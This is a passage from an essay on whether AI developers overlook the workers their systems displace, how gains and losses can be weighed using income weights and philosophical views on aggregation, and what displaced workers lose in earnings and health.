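Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining public input with expert judgement. For instance, the public could say which considerations matter, and experts could add any that it had missed. In the chatbot case, an expert could add the agents' losses even if no customer had mentioned them. The customers might still decide that shorter waits mattered more, but they would make that decision knowing what the agents would lose.

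## Do developers overlook the people who lose?

Experts can add the agents' losses to a public debate only if somebody has estimated them. Developers could estimate them first, because they know what a system will be able to do before it goes on sale. Critics say they seldom try. As with the tomato harvester, developers' ordinary way of working may leave out the people who lose, without anyone wishing them harm. But developers who say nothing about the losses may instead know about them and have reasons to ignore them, or may have concluded that the gains are larger.

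### How a target crowds out other effects

A manager who orders a chatbot usually wants something broad, such as better customer service. Engineers can't program or test that directly, so they choose a target they can measure, such as the share of enquiries the chatbot closes without a human. They then use this target to compare versions, and their managers use it to decide whether the project is succeeding.

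Suppose the team has two versions ready. Version A closes 70 per cent of the company's 100,000 weekly enquiries. Version B closes 66 per cent because it passes more of the difficult ones to people. If each agent handles 200 enquiries a week, version B keeps 20 more agents in work. The team's chart shows version A's four-point lead but not the 20 jobs. In the company's accounts, cutting those jobs appears as a saving on wages.

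An engineer who worries about the agents has no figure to compare with those four points. Nobody has asked for one, and finding it would take time that the team could spend on the closure rate. The target so leads the team to neglect effects it might otherwise have cared about.

It therefore matters who chooses the target. Usually the company paying for the system does, because the vendor builds what the company wants to buy. Callers can influence that choice by taking their business elsewhere, but the agents can't, because they buy nothing from either firm.

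Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) named two mistakes that developers make. Developers fall into the "framing trap" when they define a system too narrowly, for instance as the chatbot and its callers, and leave out people whose treatment affects whether the result is fair. They fall into the "ripple effect trap" when they don't foresee how a new tool will change the habits and values of the organisation that adopts it. For example, a call centre that starts tracking closure rates may come to see patient agents as slow.

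In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how a company developed a target. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American firm. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold those details to dealers as "leads". CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

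The staff first had to decide what a good lead was. Some thought it depended on the applicant's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock, but they all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business. They decided to predict which dealer would be most likely to finance each applicant, but few dealers shared their decisions, so there was too little data. The staff turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges such as 476 to 525. Market research suggested that a score above 500 made a loan much more likely, so the staff ended up trying to predict which side of 500 each applicant's score fell on. The models did barely better than chance for people near that line, and the company halted the project.

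If CarCorp had matched applicants to dealers, nearly everyone would have had some chance of reaching one, but under the 500 rule it might never have sent dealers anyone below 500. Passi and Barocas report that the staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of the system. The available data, the cost of buying more and the needs of the business influenced the choice of formulation much more. The borrowers were not CarCorp's customers, and every definition of a good lead concerned what a dealer would want.

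This is one project at one firm, although Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several of the firm's other projects. It supports the crowding-out account fairly well, but a team that paid more attention to the borrowers would still have had to make a value judgement about what to do. Matching would have repeated any biases in the dealers' past decisions, while the 500 rule might have led dealers to consider people they used to turn away.

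Sometimes a system meets its target by moving money from one group to another. Passi and Barocas give the example of American universities that predict how large a discount would attract each applicant. A university can take a $20,000 scholarship meant for one poor student and split it among four wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Their remaining fees bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. If the target is revenue, the change counts as a success, and the figures don't include the student who would have received the scholarship.

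### What an average hides

Developers who do measure the effect on people often report an average, which can hide large differences between those people. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of Google's AI tutor in Sierra Leone, for which the researchers published enough detail to examine such differences. Google ran the trial with Fab AI, an organisation that works on technology for the children who learn least.

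The researchers randomly assigned half of 48 mathematics classes in 12 schools to use the tutor in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs at a shared device. The other classes had their usual lessons. An outside firm tested the pupils before and after. Those in the tutor classes finished 0.258 standard deviations ahead on average, roughly enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.488.

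Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. The researchers estimated the relationship as a straight line:

gain = 0.250 + 0.195 × b

Here b is the pupil's score before the trial, in standard deviations from the average. A pupil one standard deviation above average gained about 0.445, and one a standard deviation below gained about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much. The difference between the two school years was even larger. Grade 8 pupils with the tutor did about 0.35 better than those without it, while Grade 7 pupils with the tutor did 0.078 worse. Only 16 of the classes were in Grade 7, so that result could easily change in a larger trial.

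Judged by total improvement, the trial was a success, but it did very little for the pupils who were furthest behind. The average of 0.258 cannot show which of these results should matter more.

The trial is also evidence that developers sometimes consider how a system's effects are distributed. Google and Fab AI reported that the strongest pupils had benefited most, noted that new educational tools often widen gaps, and said they hoped to do the opposite. Comparing strong pupils with weak ones took little extra work because they had a test score for every pupil. Developers can study differences among their users much more easily than losses among people who don't use the system. A chatbot vendor, for example, has plenty of data about callers but probably none about agents who have left.

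### What researchers write about harm

Researchers used to write very little about the people their work might harm. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, and noted how each paper justified its project. Fifteen papers connected the project to a need in society, and one discussed its potential harm. The papers mostly praised their methods for qualities such as performance, efficiency and novelty.

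This finding is now mainly of historical interest, and it was always better evidence of what researchers wrote than of what they thought. Some papers describe general techniques with no obvious losers. Researchers who expected reviewers to care about performance also had little reason to write about harm.

NeurIPS tried to change this in 2020 by asking authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024) reports that a review found the quality of these statements "spotty at best". Authors now answer a checklist, which is reproduced in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026). The checklist's examples of harm include disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions about particular groups, and threats to privacy and security, but not lost work. These are only examples, but an author could read them all without thinking about the 500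 agents.

It is hard to tell whether researchers now pay more attention to the people who might lose, because later studies measure something else. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) counts a sentence as engaging with society even if it only mentions using political tweets as data. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) covers only abstracts, which have little room to discuss harm. A researcher could repeat the 2021 count on recent papers and add a separate category for displacement.

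### What companies build and what they abandon

Companies' choices are more revealing than academic papers, which rarely put anyone out of work. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) compared those choices with what workers want. Between January and May 2025, the researchers surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer tasks. For each familiar task, workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do it for them completely. The survey first asked them to consider whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their jobs.

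On average, workers favoured automating 46.1 per cent of the tasks, usually because it would free their time for more valuable work. Workers in arts, design and media favoured automating only 17.1 per cent. Shao and colleagues then used a language model to match the tasks to companies backed by Y Combinator, a startup investor. In 41.0 per cent of the matches, workers had little desire to automate the task.

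This result is better evidence that startups are indifferent to workers' wishes than that they act against them. Workers were positive about handing over fewer than half of the tasks, so startups that picked tasks at random would probably have chosen ones workers didn't want to hand over about half the time. Shao and colleagues also found no significant difference in the number of companies per task between the tasks workers wanted to hand over and those they didn't. Most of the matched tasks were in software development and business analysis.

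Workers' preferences are also a poor measure of what they could lose. A support agent may be glad to hand over password resets to AI, then lose her job because they were half of her work. The survey did not cover people who hoped to enter an occupation. Shao and colleagues also acknowledge that some workers may not have known what AI could do or may have been afraid to answer honestly.

Developers seem to misjudge even the people who will use their tools. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers and 197 developers what an AI system should be like when it helps with 171 tasks. The developers aimed for polite, strict and imaginative systems, while the workers wanted straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. The survey did not cover job losses, and its "developers" were mostly software, data and IT engineers, not only people who build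 AI. Still, if developers misjudge their own users, they are unlikely to do better with people they never meet.

If developers took displacement seriously, it should sometimes stop a project. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organisations abandon AI systems, using 91 cases from a public database of AI incidents. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of them, and bias and privacy were each a factor in 41. The paper does not report how many cases involved job losses. The database mostly covers systems already in use that caused a public controversy, and a company that gradually stops hiring is unlikely to cause one.

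Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 projects that their organisations had abandoned. The survey listed labour displacement as a possible reason, but nobody chose it for any of the 12. The respondents described another five projects that had gone ahead but that they thought should have been dropped, and they cited no ethical concerns for those. Across all 17 projects, they cited technical problems such as poor data in 14 and ethical concerns in only three.

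Twelve abandoned projects are too few to show that displacement never matters. Several of them, such as a system for COVID-19 travel warnings and another for finding fraudulent cryptocurrency users, probably threatened few jobs. Organisations may also give one reason for dropping a system and act on another. Stanford University withdrew its language model Alpaca after critics complained about misinformation, but its spokesperson publicly mentioned only the cost of maintaining the model.

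The survey provides more evidence about how organisations decide. Most respondents knew of no set process for deciding whether to build a system, just as the University of California had none for assessing how its research affected particular groups. One respondent noticed that a system for extracting details from leases might produce false information and warned the client, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first", and the work continued.

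### Practitioners and the public

People who work on AI also seem to have different concerns from everyone else. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) compares 175 AI practitioners with a representative sample of 743 Americans and 755 people who do paid tasks online. The practitioners rated values such as fairness as less important than the representative sample did, and prioritized them differently. Liberal respondents were more likely to put fairness first, but respondents who reported experiencing discrimination were not. A more diverse staff might therefore change a company's priorities less than expected, although women and Black respondents did rate the values as more important overall.

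*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) found that the public had a much more negative view of AI's effect on society than practitioners did. In its 2025 survey, 83 per cent of public respondents thought the present effect was negative, against 46 per cent of practitioners. For the future, the figures were 77 and 51 per cent. The survey covered 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners, recruited through university mailing lists, industry contacts, Reddit, other social media and a survey-exchange site. Most were European, more than half were millennials, and 30 per cent of the public group worked in technology, so the percentages do not describe the population of any country.

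The direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. Loakman and Lin cite a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people who had published on AI. It also found the experts considerably more optimistic than the public, including about the economy.

The 2025 survey did ask about one group that stands to lose, the owners of data used to train AI. It asked whether companies should be allowed to train AI on public data, including copyrighted work, without the owners' consent. Among practitioners, 31 per cent said yes, compared with 4 per cent of the public. Loakman and Lin point to a possible conflict of interest, since easier access to data can help practitioners' research and careers. But 64 per cent of practitioners opposed the practice, even though many might have benefited from it.

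### Inattention, incentives or belief

Nearly all developers must know by now that AI may cost people their jobs, but they may never have asked whose jobs their own product threatens. The CarCorp case and the NeurIPS checklist both suggest that developers overlook this more specific question. So do the interviews that *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* reviews. The researchers interviewed had few tools or guidelines for thinking about harm and had to work it out largely on their own.

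The same interviews also suggest that incentives play a part. Thinking about harm takes time, and researchers who wanted to publish quickly had reason to skip it. A vendor has a stronger reason, because a study showing that its product will displace 500 people could upset employees and attract regulators without raising sales. The leases client is a small example of what can happen when a developer does speak up.

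Some developers have thought about displacing workers and decided in favour of it. The founders of Mechanize can't have overlooked job losses, since their stated aim is to automate all work, and they argue that the benefits will be enormous. Other developers may hold a milder version of this belief without having written it down. They would not mention the people who lose in every paper, just as an engineer who designs a more efficient engine doesn't discuss petrol stations. A paper that leaves these people out is therefore weak evidence that its developers overlooked them.

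Some practitioners in Loakman and Lin's sample fit neither group well. They thought AI was doing more harm than good, yet they still worked in the field. Loakman and Lin suggest that some may hope to steer it in a better direction. Money and careers are other plausible reasons to stay. But these respondents may have been thinking about misinformation rather than jobs, since the reliability of information was the area they and the public viewed most negatively.

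The three explanations predict different behaviour, which researchers could test:

| Explanation | Developers see an estimate of job losses | Someone covers the cost of saving the jobs | Forecasts developers make before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Many change the design | Few change it until they learn of the losses | Missing or far off |
| Incentives | Few change the design | Many change it | Fairly accurate, but private |
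| Considered belief | Few change it, unless the losses surprise them | Few change it | Fairly accurate, and set against the expected gains |

An experiment could cover the first two tests at once. Many teams would choose between a system that replaces agents and a slightly less profitable one that assists them. Researchers would give a random half of the teams an estimate of the job losses, and offer a separately chosen random half enough money to make up for the lower profit. If the estimate alone changed many decisions, the likely cause would be inattention. If only the money did, the likely cause would be incentives. If neither changed much, the teams probably thought that replacing the agents was better.

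The forecasts would take longer to check. Before launch, developers would record how many people they expected to lose work and who those people were, and researchers would compare this with what had happened two years later. Internal documents could also help. If a company's planning papers contain a careful estimate of displacement that its public statements leave out, inattention could not explain the omission.

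Developers who own shares in their company have a financial reason to believe optimistic forecasts. Even if their beliefs are sincere, they may not notice this influence. Researchers could test for it by asking equally knowledgeable people with no stake in the company to make the same forecasts. If the developers were consistently more optimistic and were wrong more often, their financial incentives would probably be part of the reason.

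Incentives and specific inattention together seem the best explanation for most commercial products, though considered belief seems more important at companies that openly aim to replace workers. This judgement is tentative because none of these studies observed a team deciding whether to displace anyone.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Klinova and Korinek's questions, or a method such as value sensitive design, could help developers who have not thought about the agents. They would do little for a vendor that already knows how its system affects the agents and would lose customers by acting on that knowledge. Only a law, a tax or pressure from the agents is likely to change that vendor's decision. Developers who believe the customers gain more than the agents lose don't need a reminder or a fine at first, but their belief depends on how they compared the gains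 with the losses.

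## Can gains and losses be put on one scale?

To judge whether customers gain more than workers lose, a developer has to measure both in the same unit, usually dollars. Suppose an AI support system saves 2 million customers $10 each, or $20 million, and costs 1,000 workers $16,000 each, or $16 million. Each customer earns $60,000 a year and each worker earns $40,000. Nobody else gains or loses. The gains exceed the losses by $4 million, so the system passes the compensation test.

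Adding up dollars would give the same total if the workers earned $400,000, but most people would probably worry less about them in that case, because $16,000 matters less to someone who earns that much.

### Weighting dollars by income

A distributional weight, which makes a poorer person's dollar count for more, puts it back in. The usual formula is:

weight = (reference income / person's income)^η

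The reference income, here the customers' $60,000, gets a weight of 1. Picking a different one would multiply every weight by the same factor, so it could not turn a net gain into a net loss. The exponent η (eta), which economists call the elasticity of marginal utility, sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 0, every dollar counts the same. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and if η is 2, a quarter as much.

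At η = 1, the workers' weight is 60,000 / 40,000, or 1.5. Their $16 million loss then counts as $24 million, so the net gain of $4 million becomes a net loss of $4 million. Gains and losses are equal at a weight of 20 / 16, or 1.25, which corresponds to an η of about 0.55. Anyone who thinks η is higher should reject the system if nobody compensates the workers.

### Why one weight is too small for a large loss

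A weight of 1.5 is right for the first dollar a worker loses. By the time she has lost $16,000, she is living on $24,000, and the next dollar has a weight of 60,000 / 24,000, or 2.5. To count her whole loss, an analyst has to value each dollar at the income she has left when she loses it. At η = 1, this amounts to measuring well-being by the logarithm of income:

60,000 × ln(40,000 / 24,000) ≈ $30,650

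Each worker's loss therefore counts as about $30,650 instead of $24,000, and the net result is a loss of about $10.65 million. The correction makes almost no difference to the customers, because $10 hardly changes their income. The same calculation for other values of η gives:

| η | Workers' weight | Net result with a single weight | Net result counting the whole loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | +$4.00m | +$4.00m |
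| 0.5 | 1.22 | +$0.40m | −$2.08m |
| 1 | 1.50 | −$4.00m | −$10.65m |
| 1.3 | 1.69 | −$7.10m | −$17.41m |
| 1.4 | 1.76 | −$8.23m | −$19.99m |

Counting the whole loss also lowers the point at which the verdict changes, from an η of about 0.55 to about 0.35.

These figures assume that each worker takes the whole loss in one year. If she could spread it over ten years, by borrowing or drawing on savings, she would live on $38,400 a year, and at η = 1 her loss would count as only about $24,500. People with no savings can't do this, so the same loss in dollars does them more harm.

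The loss may also be unequal. Suppose half the workers immediately find equally good jobs and the others lose $32,000 each. The average loss is unchanged and the total is still $16 million, but at η = 1 it now counts as about $48 million, because 500 people have only $8,000 to live on.

### Who picks the exponent?

Governments have had to choose a value for η because they compare gains and losses to different people whenever they build a road or regulate a factory. *The Green Book* (2026), the British Treasury's guidance on appraising public spending and regulation, uses 1.3, which the Treasury describes as an estimate "based on a review of international evidence". Officials who use weights compare a group's median income with the national median, after adjusting for household size, and must show the weighted result beside the unweighted one.

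It uses a different number when it compares the present with the future. Future people will probably be richer, so an extra pound should do them less good, and officials need η to work out how much less. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and adopts 1.0. The figure of 1.3 comes from Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, who in 2008 compared people's incomes with how happy they said they were, in surveys covering more than 50 countries. (The discounting guidance refers to consumption instead of income, but the idea is much the same.)

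In 2023, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the White House, chose 1.4 as its estimate of how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person's income rises. Its *Circular A-4* let agencies decide whether to weight gains and losses by income, but those that did also had to report the unweighted total. OMB based the number on a survey of the evidence, including studies of how people deal with risk in insurance, the stock market and work. Estimates varied widely, but values between 1 and 2 were common.

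Attitudes to risk can reveal η because people deciding whether to gamble compare being richer with being poorer. Suppose someone who earns $60,000 is offered an even chance of earning $90,000 or $40,000 instead. The average is $65,000, but if her η is 1, she won't care whether she takes the gamble. She will refuse if her η is higher and accept if it is lower.

In the example, the system fails whether η is 1.0, 1.3, 1.4 or 1.5, so the choice that matters is whether to use weights at all. In a closer case, the exact value could matter. If each worker lost $12,500 and the analyst used a single weight, the system would pass at 1.0 and fail at 1.3, which are the British government's two official values.

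Critics objected to putting such a choice inside a formula. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center (2023) warned that weights would make policymakers think they were making a scientific decision when "the value judgment is buried in the numbers". It also feared that showing two totals would confuse the public. This criticism is fair, but as OMB pointed out, the traditional total also has weights, all equal to 1.

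American agencies have also long put the same value on a given reduction in anyone's risk of dying, even though richer people will pay more for it. OMB observed that this is already a form of income weighting. So an agency that adds up wages dollar for dollar has to explain why it weights for income when it values a lower risk of death but not when it values lost income.

Accounting methods can also obscure the workers' losses. Much of the money the customers save is money the workers used to earn, and OMB allowed agencies to leave such transfers out of their estimates of benefits and costs if they listed them separately. A report on the support system could then show a benefit of $4 million in its main total and put the $16 million transfer in another table. If agencies calculated a weighted total, OMB required them to count both the customers' gains and the workers' losses from the transfer.

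The American weights were soon withdrawn. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), an executive order of 31 January, directed OMB's director to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 version. OMB rescinded the 2023 circular in February, according to Dudley's *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025). In April, OMB director Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) also replaced the 2023 guidance on federal programmes with a version from 1992. The 2003 circular asks agencies to describe distributional effects separately from efficiency, so officials decide how much those effects matter. The administration changed in the fifteen months between the 2023 circular and its rescission, but the evidence on η can hardly have changed much in that time.

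### Votes, the largest loss and actual payment

Other rules avoid choosing an exponent, though each ignores something the weighted sum includes. The table assumes that nobody pays the workers, except in the last row:

| Rule | Does the system pass? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add up dollars | Yes | Each worker loses more than $20,000 |
| Weight by income (η = 1, whole loss) | No | Each worker loses less than about $11,300 |
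| Majority vote | Yes | More people lose than gain |
| Avoid the largest individual loss | No | No worker loses more than $10 |
| Pay the workers in full | Yes | Paying them costs more than $20 million |

If everyone voted in their own interest, the system would win with 99.95 per cent of the vote. It would win by the same margin if each customer saved only one cent, because each person gets one vote regardless of how much they have at stake.

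The rule about the largest loss has the opposite fault. Rejecting the system costs each customer $10, while adopting it costs each worker $16,000, so the rule excludes the system. The rule would still exclude it if there were only one worker and 2 billion customers, even though the customers would save $20 billion in total.

If the customers paid $8 each, each worker could receive the full $16,000, and the customers would still keep $2 each, or $4 million in total. Every rule in the table would then accept the system, whatever the value of η, because nobody would lose. This holds as long as getting each dollar to a worker costs no more than $1.25, including the dollar itself, and $16,000 covers what each worker lost.

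### Can many small savings outweigh one serious loss?

If nobody pays, weights alone don't settle the matter. At η = 1, the workers' losses count as $30.65 million, so the system would pass if it had a little over 3 million customers instead of 2 million. Some philosophers think no number of customers should be enough.

John Taurek argued against adding up different people's losses in his 1977 article *Should the Numbers Count?* He imagined having enough of a drug to save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Most people would save the five. Taurek said he would toss a coin, to give each of the six an equal chance. He reasoned that each person stands to lose one life, and nobody suffers the loss of five. He likewise denied that many people's mild headaches add up to anything as bad as one person's migraine. In the same way, each customer gains $10 from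 the support system, and nobody gains the $20 million total.

Few philosophers accept Taurek's coin toss, but many share the thought behind it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that someone could reasonably reject. On his view, each person objects on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot add up to a large one. He described a man trapped in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks during a World Cup broadcast. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thought the station should do so however many people were watching. Unlike Taurek, he would save the larger group when each person faces the same loss, because otherwise the extra people would make no difference to the decision.

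Other philosophers think that small benefits do add up, and that people accept this every day. Alastair Norcross pointed out in 1997 that a lower speed limit would save lives, yet most of us don't think a government must impose one, even though drivers gain mainly convenience from the higher limit. He also argued that preventing a slightly smaller harm to many more people seems better than preventing a larger harm to one, and that if this comparison is repeated with smaller and smaller harms, some number of headaches eventually outweighs a death. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the comparisons.

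Alex Voorhoeve tried to find a middle position in a 2014 article, *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* He thought we should save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm, but should save a large enough number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one from death. In his view, claims can be added together only if they are serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Roughly, a weaker claim is serious enough if the person who has it could decently put it ahead of a stranger's stronger claim in a choice between just the two of them.

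A customer would seem rather callous if they kept $10 rather than give it up to spare a stranger a $16,000 loss. So on Voorhoeve's view the customers' claims are irrelevant, and even 2 million of them don't weigh against the workers' claims. If the same $20 million went to 2,000 customers who each saved $10,000, their claims would probably be relevant, and the system might be acceptable. Adding up dollars gives the same answer in both cases. Voorhoeve's view gives different answers, which seems right, but there is no formula for deciding whether a saving of $500 would be large enough to be relevant.

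His view also has trouble with repetition. Suppose companies introduce 1,000 such systems, each serving the same 2 million people and each putting a different 1,000 of them out of work. Everyone saves a total of $10,000, which is no longer trivial, but the half who lose their jobs also lose $16,000, leaving them $6,000 worse off. Someone who judged each system separately would reject all 1,000, yet might accept them as a package. This is probably the best reply on behalf of the customers, since people live with many technologies at once. But the package still leaves a million people worse off, which strengthens the case for a general rule about who should compensate them.

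The example also differs from the philosophers' cases because customers can share money with the workers, while nobody can share out a life or take over part of a stranger's electric shocks. On Scanlon's approach, a worker can object to losing $16,000 when each customer could prevent it by giving up $8 of a $10 saving. A customer who objected to paying would have a much weaker complaint. So someone who refuses to add up small savings has to oppose the system only if the workers get nothing.

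### What money leaves out

The example assumes that $16,000 makes a worker as well off as before. The money might replace her wages but not everything else she got from the job. In a 2016 article, Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argued that work can provide four goods besides money: becoming excellent at something, contributing to society, belonging to a community and gaining recognition. People can find these elsewhere, such as in a choir or by raising children. But most adults spend so much time at work that losing a job may leave them with few other ways to get them.

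Economists can include such losses by asking how much money a worker would accept in exchange. If she would want more than $4,000 on top of her lost income, the system fails even with every dollar counted equally. When officials cannot put a price on an effect, HM Treasury recommends that they work out how large its value would have to be to change the decision, then explain whether that is likely. This method is useful here because it is easier to judge whether a lost job is worth more or less than $4,000 beyond the pay than to name an exact figure.

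The figure could also be negative, because answering angry callers all day is hard work and some agents might be glad to stop if they could keep their income. A worker's answer depends too on what she has come to expect, so someone who has never had a satisfying job may ask for very little.

Some people would object to the question itself. A teacher might say that no payment could make up for children being taught by a machine. She may mean that people owe it to children to teach them, so money is the wrong kind of thing to offer, however large the sum. An economist can record her answer as a refusal to sell, but that provides no figure to add up.

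### How people without training reason about AI

Ordinary people use both kinds of reasoning. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people about ten possible uses of AI. One hundred considered systems that would do the work of a lawyer, a primary school teacher, an IT support specialist, a telemarketer, or an official who decides eligibility for government programmes. The other 97 considered personal uses related to health, such as planning meals. For each use, participants said whether it should be developed, why, and what would change their minds.

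They were more willing to accept the personal uses. On average, about 84 per cent of answers favoured developing them, compared with 59 per cent for systems that would do people's jobs. Support for these systems varied greatly by job, with about 83 per cent wanting an AI IT support specialist but only 38 per cent wanting an AI teacher.

Mun and colleagues sorted the reasons into cost-benefit reasons, which concern results such as saving time, and rule-based reasons, which concern the act itself, such as a belief that a person ought to do the job. Cost-benefit reasoning appeared in 91 per cent of the explanations about IT support. Rule-based reasoning was most common for the teacher, at 30 per cent, followed by the lawyer at 22 per cent. One participant wrote that with young children "a human touch is 100% necessary". People who gave rule-based reasons were more likely to oppose a system and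 were more confident in their answers.

For the five jobs, harm to society was the condition participants most often gave for changing their answer. It appeared in about half the responses, slightly more often than worries about whether the system would work. One participant would oppose an AI lawyer if "it puts too many human lawyers out of work", which implies that they would accept some smaller number of job losses. Another opposed the AI telemarketer because it threatened their own job.

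IT support is the closest of the ten to the invented support system, so the study suggests that many people would be willing to judge such a system by its results. It doesn't show that they would accept the system if they knew 1,000 workers would lose $16,000 each, because the survey gave no such figures. It also had no question about whether small gains to many people could outweigh a large loss to one. A rule that only humans should teach children differs from Scanlon's refusal to add up complaints, although both can lead someone to reject a system whose total gains exceed its total losses.

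The study also cannot show whether rules lead people to oppose a system, or whether people who already dislike it look for a rule to explain why. The percentages are rough, because the participants came from an online survey site and OpenAI's o1-mini model classified their reasons, though its agreement with human readers on a sample of 100 was mostly moderate to near-perfect. Despite these limits, a company that answered objections to an AI teacher with a larger estimate of its benefits would probably fail to address what many objectors cared about.

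### Which parts are facts

Researchers can help establish how many workers lose their jobs, how much each one loses, whether they can spread the loss over time, and what they would accept in exchange. They can also estimate how much less an extra dollar benefits someone with a higher income. These are factual questions, and better answers could change the verdict on the support system under several of the rules.

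Using η to weigh a worker's loss against a customer's gain adds the value judgement that an equal change in well-being matters equally whoever experiences it. A person's choices between gambles can't establish this, because they show only how she compares her own possible incomes. Someone could accept 1.3 as a correct estimate and still use a higher number because they think the worst-off have a stronger claim, or refuse to use weights at all because they think a fair result is whatever buyers and sellers freely agree to.

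Deciding whose losses to include is also a value judgement, and it can matter more than η. HM Treasury defines social value as the value a proposal brings to people living in the United Kingdom. If a British agency applied that definition to a system whose workers were all in Manila, it would exclude their losses, and the result would be a net gain of $20 million at any value of η. If the agency included them, the losses of a worker earning a tenth of the reference income would have a weight of 10 at η = 1.

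No survey or experiment can establish whether 2 million small savings may be added up and weighed against one person's livelihood, or whether money is the right compensation for lost work. Compensating the workers would make most of these judgements unnecessary, because people who disagree about η and adding up small gains could all accept a system that left nobody worse off. They would still have to agree on what counts as full compensation, and someone would actually have to pay it.

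## Are people who lose work compensated?

American workers who lose a long-held job usually get compensation for only a small part of their losses, and people who are never hired because of AI normally get nothing. The tomato pickers weren't compensated either, although the winners could have paid them. This weakens the case for relying on taxes to make outcomes fair.

### What a lost job costs

The best-known estimates of the cost of losing a job come from Social Security records for 1974 to 2008. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) studied men aged 50 or under who had worked for the same firm for at least three years and left while it was cutting its workforce by 30 per cent or more. The firms had at least 50 employees. They compared these men with similar men who kept their jobs, so the loss includes any pay rises the displaced men missed.

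Men laid off while the economy was growing lost 25 per cent of their previous earnings in the first year, and men laid off in a recession lost 39 per cent. Ten to twenty years later, the losses were still about 10 per cent for the first group and 15 to 20 per cent for the second. Most people who lose a job find another, so lower pay or shorter hours probably explain most of the loss.

To get a single figure, Davis and von Wachter added up the losses over 20 years, counting later ones for less:

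total loss = Σ L(s) / 1.05^(s − 1), for s = 1 to 20

Here L(s) is the amount lost in year s, so $10,000 lost in year 11 counts as about $6,140. The total loss averaged 1.7 years of previous earnings. It was 1.4 years for men displaced when unemployment was below 6 per cent, and 2.8 years when it was above 8 per cent. Women lost 1.5 years' earnings on average.

These figures describe serious cases. Davis and von Wachter think many job losses, perhaps most, cause little hardship. An agent with a year at a call centre would probably lose less. Firms may also lay off the people with the worst prospects, which would make displacement look more harmful than it is. An earlier study by von Wachter and others checked for this by comparing everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with workers at other firms. The estimated losses were very similar.

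An agent who earned $40,000 and lost 1.4 years' pay would be $56,000 worse off, not $16,000 as in the support system example. Just 358 such losses would outweigh the customers' $20 million in savings, although those savings might also continue for years.

Technology makes the earnings losses that follow a layoff larger, even when it didn't cause the layoff. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) estimate that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss. They used online job adverts to measure how much each occupation's demand for computer and software skills grew between 2007 and 2017, and compared this with a survey of displaced workers. Workers from the occupations where this demand grew most lost the most earnings. In a summary of the study, they explain that these workers often lacked the skills for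 new jobs in their old occupation and switched to another. They suggest that retraining may help.

A technology can also help an occupation while harming people already in it. *Technology and Labor Displacement*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, compared the text of patents with the tasks in different jobs, then looked at American workers' earnings. Technologies that complemented workers raised an occupation's employment and total pay, but its older and highly paid workers still tended to lose earnings. A government that looked only at those totals would not see anyone to compensate.

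Displacement can also affect health. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the earnings of Pennsylvania workers in the 1970s and 1980s with death records up to 2006. Among men with long service, death rates were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected in the year after displacement, and still 10 to 15 per cent higher twenty years later. A man whose normal risk of dying in a given year was 4 in 1,000 would at first face a risk of 6 to 8 in 1,000. Davis and von Wachter regard this as a very bad case, because Pennsylvania's recession was unusually deep.

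Money might prevent some of these deaths. Sullivan and von Wachter (2007) found in an earlier version of the study, *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, that lower and less stable earnings could explain an important part of the effect. But other researchers have also found higher death rates after displacement in Sweden and Norway, which have generous welfare states, so payments probably can't prevent all of the deaths.

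### What displaced workers receive

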